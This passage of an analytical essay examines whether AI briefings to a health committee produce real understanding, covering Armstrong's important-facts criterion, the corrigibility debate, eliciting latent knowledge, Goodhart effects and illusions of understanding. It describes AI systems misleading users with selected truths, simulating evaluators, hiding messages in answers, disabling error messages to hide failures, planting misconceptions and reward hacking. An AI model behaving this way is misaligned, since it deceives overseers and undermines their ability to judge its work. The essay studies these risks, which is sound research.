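Armstrong's criterion of important facts is a way to judge coverage without a list of questions. The nurse passes if no short statement that makes her understanding more accurate would radically change her verdict. A change doesn't count if further statements of this kind would undo it.

Armstrong added the "unless" clause as a fix. To show why it is needed, he describes an AI that leaves out the fact that everyone in a proposed world is under the influence of brain slugs. Most people would change their verdict on hearing this, but they might change it back on learning that brain slugs are a popular kind of hat in which people store backup memories.

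The criterion makes progress because it uses the nurse's own values to determine what matters. The chair doesn't need a complete list of important topics. He only needs someone to look for a true statement that changes her mind. One such statement, if it can't be answered, is enough to show that she hadn't understood. Failing to find one shows much less, since the search may have been poor.

The repair also creates a loophole. If an AI can follow any alarming truth with a reassuring one, then any verdict will satisfy the criterion, even a foolish one. The conversation could also continue past two statements. The hats might turn out to be compulsory, and there might be a good reason for that too, so the nurse's final verdict could depend on who spoke last. The word "short" also limits the criterion, because it excludes a fact that takes six lectures to explain, however much that fact would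 change her mind.

Most of the regress is now in the definition of "accuracy". Armstrong calls a statement accuracy-increasing if it would improve the person's understanding, which he defines by the comprehension exam. So a statement increases the nurse's accuracy if it makes her more likely to answer a randomly drawn question correctly, according to the AI's answer key. We therefore still have to check whether the questions cover what matters and whether the AI's answers are right. If the list has no questions about frail patients, telling her about them may not raise her score, in which case the statement doesn't count as accuracy-increasing. If the AI is wrong about the drug, a true statement that contradicts it could lower her score and count as making her less accurate.

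### Can questioning expose an AI that misleads?

Another approach is to question the AI about what it is doing. This came up in a 2018 discussion of *corrigibility*, which roughly means that an AI helps its user and leaves the user in control. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) describes an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photographs to put on top, even though every photograph is genuine.

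In a harder version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. His ideas are so vague that lessons about administrative costs, animal welfare or health would all fit them. Armstrong feared that a quiet chat could be as effective as brainwashing, in which case forbidding methods such as threats and slanted information would not help. He thought one would instead have to compare what the person ends up doing, believing and valuing with an ideal version of that outcome, which requires working out what people truly value.

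Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on Armstrong's post. He suggested that the user ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If the AI says it wants the user to believe something, the user can tell it to stop. If it answers dishonestly, the user can ask related questions and is likely to notice an inconsistency. To prevent that, the AI would have to tell many lies that fit together, which would be an even more brazen failure and take more sophisticated effort. Christiano thought people could use a series of such tests to tell whether their AI was behaving corrigibly or working hard to undermine their understanding, with no unclear cases in between. He added that the comment didn't perfectly capture his intuition.

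If he is right, the regress helps the user. Asking another question takes the nurse very little effort, but a lying AI has to make its answer consistent with everything it has already told her. If it has invented a survival figure, she can ask for the figure by age, by dose and by month.

Armstrong called this a better version of corrigibility than he had seen, but he replied that it is trivial to mislead someone with truthful answers. If asked about its aim, the AI could truthfully say that it was allowing the billionaire to write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified. An AI that only selects among truths has no lies to keep consistent, so the nurse will expose it only if she happens to ask about the patients who dropped out. Christiano's method therefore has the coverage problem too, because it depends on her asking the right questions.

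Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, described an AI that can mislead a user without selecting its truths to do so. It openly tells the user that he should probably value something he currently doesn't, and offers to set out the most important arguments for and against. But its grasp of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives too much weight to some kinds of argument. It also tries to make the arguments easy to understand, which has the side effect of making them very convincing. The user can ask as many questions as he likes, get honest answers and still end up with the wrong view. Dai noted that the same could happen with a factual belief or a strategy.

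Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want and leaves them no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He wasn't hoping to rule out moral error. Dai worried that small mistakes about how a person wants their values to change could compound, and that many people have only a vague idea of this themselves. He asked for an AI as competent in philosophy as in science or persuasion. The two agreed that these problems were separate from corrigibility, though Christiano gave them a significantly lower priority.

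Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested that the AI should ideally tell the billionaire every way it could see to convince him and ask which he would endorse. That would help with Armstrong's valet, but less with Dai's AI, which has already been open about its intentions.

Dai's case is the most serious of these for comprehension, because a comprehension reward trains an AI to make things easy to understand. If the AI is honestly wrong about the drug, the nurse will learn its mistake thoroughly. Her answers will be consistent with each other and with the AI's, so no amount of cross-examination will reveal a lie.

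### Eliciting latent knowledge

When only the AI can supply the answer key, the committee needs the AI to report what it knows. Christiano and colleagues call this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, uses the example of a vault that contains a diamond. An AI operates the vault's defences. Part of it, the *predictor*, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people judge plans by the forecast videos. Some plans may look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the trick in order to forecast the video.

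The designers therefore add a *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it only on cases simple enough that they are confident of the answer, and have to hope it will be equally honest about difficult ones.

At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in that training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For instance, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and says whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree wherever people can grade them and differ when a plan would fool people. If the graders make any mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it makes the same ones.

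If a human simulator supplied the answer key for a comprehension exam, the key would contain whatever someone like the nurse would conclude anyway, so she could get full marks without learning anything.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of this worry. They consider AI systems that do as well as possible on their training objective in every circumstance, and an evaluator that rewards the answers it thinks are right. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every such system will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator is perfect during training but would make mistakes outside it, training may still produce a simulator, as long as the training method doesn't favour one capable system over another.

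The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since it rules out certainty that a system is honest but doesn't establish how likely a simulator is. It also leaves room for methods that favour honest systems by other means, such as inspecting their internals. On the other hand, the proofs assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which may make the problem easier than it really is.

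### Teaching people what the AI knows

An obvious response is to improve people's understanding until they can grade the difficult cases themselves. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to do this. The assistants would propose hypotheses, design experiments and explain the results, so that people learned faster than through ordinary research. They assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and do their best.

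In their counterexample, the predictor learned about the world through *gradient descent*, the standard training procedure, which makes many small adjustments to a model to reduce its errors, while people learn by understanding each change they make to their picture of the world. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to take the same effort to reach the same knowledge. They suggest comparing a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, with a model that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second might take far more compute to train.

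ARC wants a solution that adds only a little to the cost of building the AI. Within that limit, the assistants may be unable to teach people everything the predictor has learned. A reporter could then predict what the best-informed people would believe and give that as its answer. As far as anyone could tell, it would answer every training question correctly, but it would fail to report tampering that relied on physics no human had learned.

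This case is hypothetical. ARC rejects a training strategy as soon as someone describes a plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC says it expects people could eventually understand the missing facts with enough time or help. For a drug schedule, a few more weeks of explanation might be enough. But the counterexample shows that rewarding comprehension takes extra time and effort, and that developers under competitive pressure may cut this short before people know enough to judge the plan.

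The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also invited outsiders to propose solutions, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes. One common idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task, which is close to rewarding a tutor for what its pupil can do. The reporter could earn this reward by hiding information in its choice of words, so that the other AI learned a lot from answers that told a human reader nothing true. Contestants suggested ways to remove the hidden messages, and ARC replied with subtler ways to hide them, such as in arbitrary answers to questions that people couldn't settle.

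ARC suspects that better training data won't solve ELK without a training term that depends on the model's internal structure. Researchers still try to solve it through training conditions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight ranging from poor to good, in the hope that it will extrapolate and answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. If the feedback depends only on the model's behaviour, the theorem from Friedl and colleagues still applies, so the method might work well in practice but could not guarantee honesty.

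### What a finite set of answers can show

Even with a perfect answer key, a test contains a finite number of questions. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All their answers so far fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact about the person settles which of the two they meant. The problem for testing requires only the much weaker claim that any finite set of correct answers fits more than one rule.

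The nurse may have correctly said that a late second dose did no harm to twenty patients. If all twenty were under 75, her answers don't show whether she knows that it harms older people. The human simulator is a similar case because its answers match the direct translator's on every question people have been able to grade.

Random sampling helps, but the result covers only the list of questions sampled. If the chair draws 300 questions at random from a long list and the nurse gets them all right, he can be 95% confident that she would get less than 1% of the list wrong. Someone with an error rate of 1% would answer 300 in a row correctly only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

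Schools face the same limit but can still qualify nurses, because students mostly generalise in similar ways and experienced teachers know the common mistakes well enough to write questions that reveal them. Both advantages are less dependable when an AI has chosen an explanation because people who heard it passed the test. The student may then have learned an odd rule that no teacher has come across or written a question to detect.

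### Where the checking could stop

One way to stop the regress is to check predictions against outcomes. The committee could approve a small trial, ask the nurse to predict the results and compare her predictions with the patients' records, without having to trust the AI's answer key. But five-year survival takes five years to measure, and some plans can't be reversed if the results are bad. The nurse might also predict the right result for the wrong reason. A hospital can at least count deaths itself, but in the worst case, outcomes may never reveal a problem. ARC imagines tampering so thorough that the cameras and controls are connected only to a convincing simulation, which nothing people do afterwards would expose.

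The AI could also be audited using cases with known answers. Christiano and colleagues describe a version in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers and records what really happened. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observer would then give the wrong answer. For the drug schedule, the examiners could take an old trial whose full results they know but the committee doesn't, have the AI brief the nurse on it, and then check what she believes.

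Audits can be an effective way to catch misleading briefings if the AI can't tell when it is being audited. Suppose one in ten of its briefings is misleading, whether or not it is being audited, and the examiners always notice when they know the truth. Fifty audits would then catch at least one misleading briefing with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. But the examiners can use only cases that somebody understands. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. It would work out that the operator had used flaw number 9 and pass every audit, but it would still miss a trick that no person could have thought of.

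The remaining possibility is to use adversarial agents to reveal any dark secrets about an outcome, as Armstrong suggests at the end of *The limits of corrigibility*. A second AI could earn a reward whenever it tells the nurse something short and true that makes her withdraw her approval, and the first AI could reply. The two AIs would then carry out the search that the important-facts criterion requires, so she would not have to think of the right question herself.

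Armstrong didn't expect this to solve the problem in theory. He thought it and his other partial measures could at best turn an AI's manipulation of a person into a random walk instead of a process with a goal, and he compared them to training wheels. Two AIs built from similar data may also share a blind spot, which would make the opponent no more independent than a fourth quiz. And if the two disagree about something that only an AI can work out, the nurse must again decide which to believe. She is in a much better position if the opponent claims that the frailest patients died before completing the course, because she can count those patients in the trial records.

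## Why a measure of understanding degrades when it is optimised

Optimisation degrades a proxy for understanding when something besides understanding also raises the score. Two simple models show how this happens. In the selection model, someone picks the highest-scoring explanation from a set of drafts. In the trade-off model, training changes how the AI divides its effort.

### Picking the best of many drafts

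Suppose the health authority asks its AI for 100 explanations of the drug schedule and keeps the one that readers feel they understand best. Each draft's felt understanding, F, is the sum of two parts:

F = U + P

U is the real understanding that a draft gives its readers. P is persuasive polish, such as a confident tone or an attractive layout, which makes readers feel that they understand without teaching them anything. Suppose that U and P vary independently across drafts and are normally distributed with mean zero. U has a variance of 1 and P has a variance of 4, so the standard deviation of P is twice that of U.

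F then has a variance of 5. The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about 2.51 × √5 ≈ 5.6. U accounts for a fifth of the variance in F and, because the distributions are normal, for a fifth of the winning score on average. The winning draft therefore has a U of about 1.1 and a P of about 4.5. If the authority could have chosen by U directly, the winning draft would have had a U of about 2.5.

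The winner still has about an eight in nine chance of teaching more than an average draft. But its score greatly overstates what readers have learned, and the score is a weak indicator of which leading draft is best. The correlation between F and U is 0.45 across all drafts but only about 0.15 among the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, with normal distributions, this correlation shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly.

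The result changes if P has a heavier tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The table compares the normal case with one in which P has the same variance of 4 but follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve.

| Drafts to choose from | Average U of the winner, normal polish | Average U of the winner, heavy-tailed polish |
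|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

When the distribution of polish is heavy-tailed, a very high score is much more likely to come from an extremely persuasive draft than from an unusually good explanation. The harder the authority searches, the more likely it is to find such a draft, which teaches no better than an average one.

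*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in a proxy is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal does, increasingly strict selection on the proxy eventually achieves no more of the goal than no selection. If the error's tail is thin enough and the goal has no upper limit, selection can achieve any amount of the goal.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of two reward models, which stand in for human judgement in RLHF. One of them scored 16,000 passages from a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. This is mildly reassuring, but the scores were predictions of what people would prefer, and readers' feelings of understanding might have different tails. Other researchers have found that optimising too hard against small reward models makes the results worse, which shouldn't happen if the errors are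 thin-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

They give an example of how the result can fail when polish depends on U. Suppose U is normal as before, but polish affects only middling explanations, those with U between −1 and 1. Any explanation outside that range gets a score equal to its U. Polish averages zero at every level of U and has a thin tail, but almost all the highest scores still go to middling explanations, so U can't rise above 1 however strict the selection. Something like this could happen if an excellent explanation of the drug schedule has to spell out its uncertainties, which leaves less room for a confident tone.

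When a measure's error depends on the goal, optimising the measure can make the goal worse, not just stop it improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst. Selecting strictly on the measure then favours the worst outcomes, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

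### When polish takes effort away from teaching

In the selection model, the drafts already exist and polish costs nothing. But an AI that spends part of a briefing on sounding clear has less of it left for being clear. Suppose it gives a share s of its effort to polish and the rest to teaching, with diminishing returns to both:

U = √(1 − s)

F = √(1 − s) + k√s

Here k is how strongly readers respond to polish. With no polish at all, U and F are both 1. To find the share that makes F as large as possible, set the slope of F to zero:

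k / (2√s) = 1 / (2√(1 − s)), which gives s = k² / (1 + k²)

At that point, real understanding is U = 1/√(1 + k²) and felt understanding, which the authority's ratings measure, is F = √(1 + k²). If k = 1, the AI spends half its effort on polish, real understanding falls from 1 to 0.71, and felt understanding rises from 1 to 1.41. If k = 2, it spends 80% of its effort on polish, real understanding falls to 0.45, and felt understanding rises to 2.24.

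The two models differ mainly in that selection only shrinks the gain in understanding when the distributions are normal, whereas understanding falls in the trade-off model. The AI tutor that Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz trained behaved more like the trade-off model, because its metric rose as educators' ratings of the tutor fell.

The fall in U depends on some assumptions. The square roots make the first bit of polish very effective, so shifting some effort to polish raises the score for any k above zero. If polish added ks to the score instead of k√s, this would be true only for k above 0.5. U also barely falls when readers hardly respond to polish, since k = 0.1 gives U = 0.995. The model also compares ways of dividing a fixed amount of effort. A system with k = 2 and five times as much effort would still waste 80% of it on polish, but U would be back at 1. Committees could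 therefore learn more from each new AI even if every AI wasted most of its effort on polish.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Polish is only one thing that can make a proxy diverge from understanding. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from its target, and they often occur together.

The selection model is an example of *regressional Goodhart*, in which choosing a high score also means choosing whatever noise helped to raise it. If the authority tests each draft on ten readers, the winning draft probably had unusually quick readers. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the amount by which to discount the score. In the selection model, the chair would divide the winner's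 score by five. This corrects his expectations but doesn't find him a better draft, because dividing every score by five leaves the ranking unchanged.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary briefings, those with more worked examples may well teach better, so a pilot study of ordinary briefings would support rewarding examples. But a briefing that consists of sixty examples and no general account would probably teach worse. According to *Embedded Agency*, this kind of failure is harder to anticipate because typical outputs don't show it.

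*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone raises a measure without affecting what made it correlate with the goal. Suppose committee members who ask more questions tend to understand the plan better because they have read it closely. An AI rewarded for each question could leave the doses out of its briefing, and members would then ask more questions but understand less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better only because they tend to be more informative. A reward model may learn to favour length itself, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

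*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another agent with its own goals. The designers may create this agent by offering an incentive, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people started breeding them for the money. An AI rewarded for each misconception it corrects could plant misconceptions on page one and correct them on page two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that adversarial behaviour was unlikely in its 2022 experiments because the models were too weak, but that the trends it measured may break down once models are capable enough.

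Each kind needs a different remedy. Trying each draft on a hundred readers instead of ten would reduce the effect of luck on the scores, but it would do nothing about planted misconceptions.

### Rating what one believes happened

The trade-off model assumes that readers reward polish. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) explains how even a sensible person's ratings can reward polish. It analyses RLHF when the person giving feedback sees only part of what the AI did.

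In the paper's model, the AI's behaviour produces a sequence of events, s, whose true value is G(s). The person sees only some observations of the sequence, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which events could have produced them. She rates the behaviour by the value she expects given that belief, G_obs(s). Standard RLHF treats her ratings as if she had seen everything, so it trains the AI to maximise G_obs instead of G.

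If G_obs is higher than G, the difference is her *overestimation error*. If it is lower, the difference is her *underestimation error*. Lang and colleagues use these to define two faults, each relative to some reference behaviour:

- *Deceptive inflation* raises the average overestimation error and makes the AI's behaviour look better to her.
- *Overjustification* lowers the average underestimation error but achieves less true value.

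Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. If one behaviour gets the highest ratings but is not actually the best, and another is actually the best but does not get the highest ratings, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

In one example, an AI has to install two pieces of software, one after the other, and a person reads only the log. Installing both is worth 11, stopping after the first is worth 1, and failing openly at the second is worth −4. The AI can also switch off error messages during the second installation, which would hide a failure. Suppose the person dislikes hidden failures enough that one is worth −9. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping after the first installation.

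Suppose she sees this log and thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure. She rates it at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1, higher than the −4 she gives an open failure. If the second installation works half the time, switching off the messages gets an average rating of 5, compared with 3.5 for leaving them on. But the true average value of switching them off is only 1.

If she thought a hidden failure more likely than not, switching off the messages would no longer improve the AI's rating. But her suspicion would cause a different problem, called overjustification. If the second installation is so likely to fail that the AI ought to stop after the first, she will take the short log for a cover-up. Training then favours attempting the installation anyway, because even an open failure gets a better rating than the short log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an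 entire weekly hour with an adviser going through last week's work, when a fifteen-minute summary would have told the adviser less but left time to plan the next steps.

The analysis carries over to comprehension because the nurse can't observe her own understanding directly and has to infer it from signs such as how easily she read the briefing. A briefing that leaves out the frail patients can feel just as clear to her as one about a drug that harms nobody, so rewarding that feeling of clarity can produce deceptive inflation. An AI could also overjustify by spending most of the meeting on recap questions that show her she knows the doses, leaving no time for the side effects.

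Lang and colleagues assume that people form beliefs about everything that happened and rate by expected value, which they admit is unrealistic. They also assume that what a person sees depends only on what happened, and leave aside cases in which the AI itself tells the person about it. A briefing is one of those cases, so the problem is probably worse for explanations than for logs. But if the person knew precisely how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly, the ratings would be right on average. A committee with long experience of one system might partly meet these conditions.

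As a remedy, the paper also tries telling the training procedure what the person can see and what she would conclude from it. In four test cases with simulated people, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour. The adapted version found it in three, though the paper attributes one of these successes to luck. But the remedy requires knowing what a person will believe after seeing each possible log. Even then, her ratings may not reveal all her preferences. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the error messages were on, so no number of ratings can reveal how much she minds them being off. In experiments, other researchers have observed models learning to mislead human evaluators.

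### What the evaluation leaves out

An exam can also distort an AI's teaching just by leaving something out. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that this distortion is inevitable. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who proved that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

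Wang and Huang make four main assumptions. Quality has at least two dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the AI responds to the evaluation, and it has a limited amount of effort. They also assume that each dimension has its own diminishing returns. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the AI's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designers' real goal. If w is a dimension's true importance and r is its weight in the evaluation, the AI behaves as if the dimension had this weight:

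- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)w if it doesn't

Suppose the nurse needs to understand the drug's benefits and its harms, which matter equally, but the exam covers only the benefits. Set w and r to 1, let her understanding of each topic be the square root of the effort the AI puts into it, and let the total effort be 1. The ideal is an even split, which gives her 0.71 on each topic. If λ = 0.5, the AI puts 80% of its effort into the benefits, and her understanding of the harms falls to 0.45. If λ = 0.9, those figures become 99% and 0.10.

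This is an equilibrium because, given these weights, the AI can't do better by dividing its effort differently. Adding questions about harms to the exam would help with harms, but the AI would still put too little effort into whatever the exam omitted. Wang and Huang think this explains why fixing one kind of gaming in a model tends to be followed by another kind.

The proof shows only that an AI under these conditions puts less effort than it ideally should into what the evaluation omits. It doesn't show that the AI deceives anyone, or that people understand less as training goes on. The loss can also be small. With λ = 0.5, the nurse's total understanding is 1.34 instead of 1.41.

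One of their corollaries is also wrong as stated. They divide the AI's effective weight on a dimension by its true importance and claim that a result below 1 means too little effort, even on dimensions that the evaluation covers. If r = 0.9 and λ = 0.5 in the nurse's example, the result for benefits is 0.95, but the AI spends 78% of its effort on them instead of 50%, because the effort it takes away from harms goes to benefits.

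Wang and Huang's assumptions can fail for comprehension. Topics often overlap, so a good explanation of how the drug works might teach the nurse about both benefits and harms. They accept that overlap weakens the effect, but say the effect remains as long as something the exam omits is only partly related to what it covers. The exam may also cover all of a small subject. If there are only twenty facts to know about the drug schedule, the chair can ask about all twenty.

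Whether an AI neglects some kind of understanding depends on whether that kind can change its score. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator is. But in their own model, the designers' real goal is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions, and an AI rewarded with exactly that number would have no reason to neglect any of them. In Armstrong's exam, which draws random questions from a list, everything on the list can change the score, so the AI would neglect only what the list omits or gives too little weight.

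The assumption of limited effort usually holds for comprehension, because even if an AI can write unlimited text, a committee with an hour to spare can't read it all.

Wang and Huang also argue that coverage gets worse as AI systems gain more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. The same arithmetic applies to the parts of a plan. A plan with ten parts has 45 pairs that might affect each other, so there are up to 55 things to understand. A plan with twenty parts has up to 210. If the chair can ask three questions per part, and each question covers one thing, his exam covers 55% of the smaller plan but only 29% of the larger one.

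### When optimising a proxy is safe

Optimisation is safest when it is weak. When polish was heavy-tailed, choosing the best of ten drafts helped readers more than choosing the best of 10,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how strongly to select when errors are heavy-tailed. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting a share smaller than about the top 49% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, which no rating or quiz is likely to achieve. This limit assumes that the goal has an upper bound. If the goal also has a heavy tail, selection can be much stronger before it becomes dangerous.

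Keeping the AI close to its starting point does not reliably keep optimisation weak. Kwa and colleagues prove that RLHF's penalty for straying from the original model can fail when errors in the score have heavy tails. The AI could write its usual briefings almost all the time and, very rarely, one with an extremely high score. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stayed close to zero and readers understood no more than before.

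Capping the score works better. Suppose the authority in the heavy-tailed example counts every score above 5 as 5 and picks at random among the drafts with that score. The average U of the chosen draft is then about 0.6, whether there are a thousand drafts or a million.

Strong optimisation can also be safe if the AI has no way to raise the proxy except by improving understanding (k = 0 in the trade-off model). Checking the nurse's unaided predictions against patients' records comes closer to meeting this condition than a rating does, because a confident tone in the briefing won't make her predictions better. But the AI might still give her a rule of thumb that works for the patients in the test and fails for others, so designers have to look for such shortcuts.

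Measures can also go out of date because readers change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. The measure they used to choose the algorithm's settings underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings, the measure and the real goal correlated at 0.8, but the setting that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the real goal, when 56,539 was possible. Readers who get used to an AI's style might similarly come to find its briefings clear regardless of what they contain, and a quiz tested on newcomers would not reveal this.

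The authority can therefore use fresh measures that played no part in choosing or training the AI's explanations. In the normal version of the selection model, a new panel of readers with different tastes would give the winning draft about 1.1 on average, which matches its true U, instead of the 5.6 it got from the original panel. If the authority instead averaged the scores of four such panels before choosing among the 100 drafts, the winner's U would rise to about 1.8, but it would stay at 1.1 if all four panels were swayed by the same confident tone.

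## Experiments on people: feeling that one understands and being able to show it

Polished writing can raise readers' ratings of their own understanding only if they are poor judges of how much they understand. Psychologists have tested how well people judge their understanding of everyday objects, and AI researchers have since tested the same thing with explanations written by machines.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

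Most adults think they know how a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied how trying to explain something affects people's confidence that they understand it. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they taught participants to rate their understanding on a 7-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including zips and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. At the end, they rated their understanding again on the same scale.

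People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and have found it in novices, experts and children. It was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) also describes adults as much more accurate about their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures. General boastfulness therefore can't explain the illusion, because it would inflate people's ratings for cooking pasta as much as for understanding zips.

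One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, not a lesson on short-range radio. Similarly, the nurse on the health committee knows which dose to give on which day, so she may say that she understands the plan, even though she couldn't explain why the frailest patients do badly on it.

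Learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. They assume they understand the underlying mechanism because they understand what they can observe. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. A committee member with the AI open on her laptop might therefore rate her understanding higher than she would without it.

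The chair could reduce the illusion with little effort by asking each member to write out how the plan works before rating their understanding again. However, the second rating still measures felt understanding. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. If so, ratings may fall partly because people become more modest in general, and the chair can't assume that a member who lowers her rating has found the important gap in her understanding.

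### Clarity as a signal to stop thinking

Philosophers disagree about how much weight the feeling of understanding deserves. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that scientists should largely ignore it, because biases and other psychological influences easily distort it. He thought they could recognise a good explanation much more reliably by checking whether it makes good predictions. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses Keil's experiments to argue that scientists may suffer from the illusion too.

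The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) why this would make people easy to exploit. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough about something. Nguyen suggests that they often use the feeling of clarity for this, investigating further while they are confused and moving on once the matter feels clear. Anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can therefore get people to stop before they find the flaws.

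Nguyen asks what real understanding feels like to work out how someone might fake the feeling. People feel pleasure when scattered facts fit together, and afterwards they feel able to categorise new cases and explain them easily. A manipulator would therefore offer a few simple categories that seem to explain everything. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which blame all disagreement on a hidden enemy, and rankings such as the Human Development Index, which reduce a country's quality of life to a single number.

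The manipulator has two advantages over an honest teacher. The manipulator's account doesn't have to be true, so the manipulator can change anything that makes it less satisfying. It also only has to hold up until the audience stops examining it. The manipulator can also make another topic confusing to draw attention away from the flawed one. An AI that wanted the committee to overlook the frail patients could describe them in one smooth sentence and spend four difficult pages on the drug's chemistry.

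None of this requires bad intentions. Nguyen compares the harmless case to an excellent pastry shop, which is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat well. He also considers a bureaucratic measure that officials designed for accounting but other offices copied because people found it satisfying. On the account of function he draws on, satisfying people is then part of the measure's function. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose training keeps whatever made readers feel they understood.

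Nguyen presents all this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. The best-supported part concerns *fluency*, or how easy something is to take in. Researchers have found that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a more legible font.

### Inquiry has to stop somewhere

Nguyen objects that Trout's advice suits thinkers with practically unlimited time, and he doesn't conclude that people should ignore the feeling of clarity. A scientific community can test an explanation for decades, but a committee has to vote. As the regress of checks showed, the chair could always run another test, so he needs some reason to stop. In later work, Nguyen argues that people have to take shortcuts and trust one another because the world is too big for anyone to understand alone.

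Keil's own research also supports a more favourable view of shallow understanding. Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that people have skeletal frameworks of expectations, use them to build fuller explanations when needed, and can judge and rely on what other people know. The nurse may not be able to explain the survival statistics, but she can reasonably leave them to the statistician, as long as he understands them.

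A complete explanation would also be too much to ask for. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) points out that scientific explanations always leave something out, and asks whether scientists therefore generally suffer from illusions of understanding. He answers that they can protect themselves by treating every explanation as provisional and using tools such as preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the data. A committee could similarly write down, before the programme begins, which results would lead it to stop the programme.

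The feeling of clarity can even be quite accurate. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that fluency is a good guide to truth when people encounter more true statements than false ones, and that it gets better as the proportion of true statements rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of true statements and 40% of false ones feel easy to follow. If 90% of the statements someone reads are true, a statement that feels easy is true with a probability of

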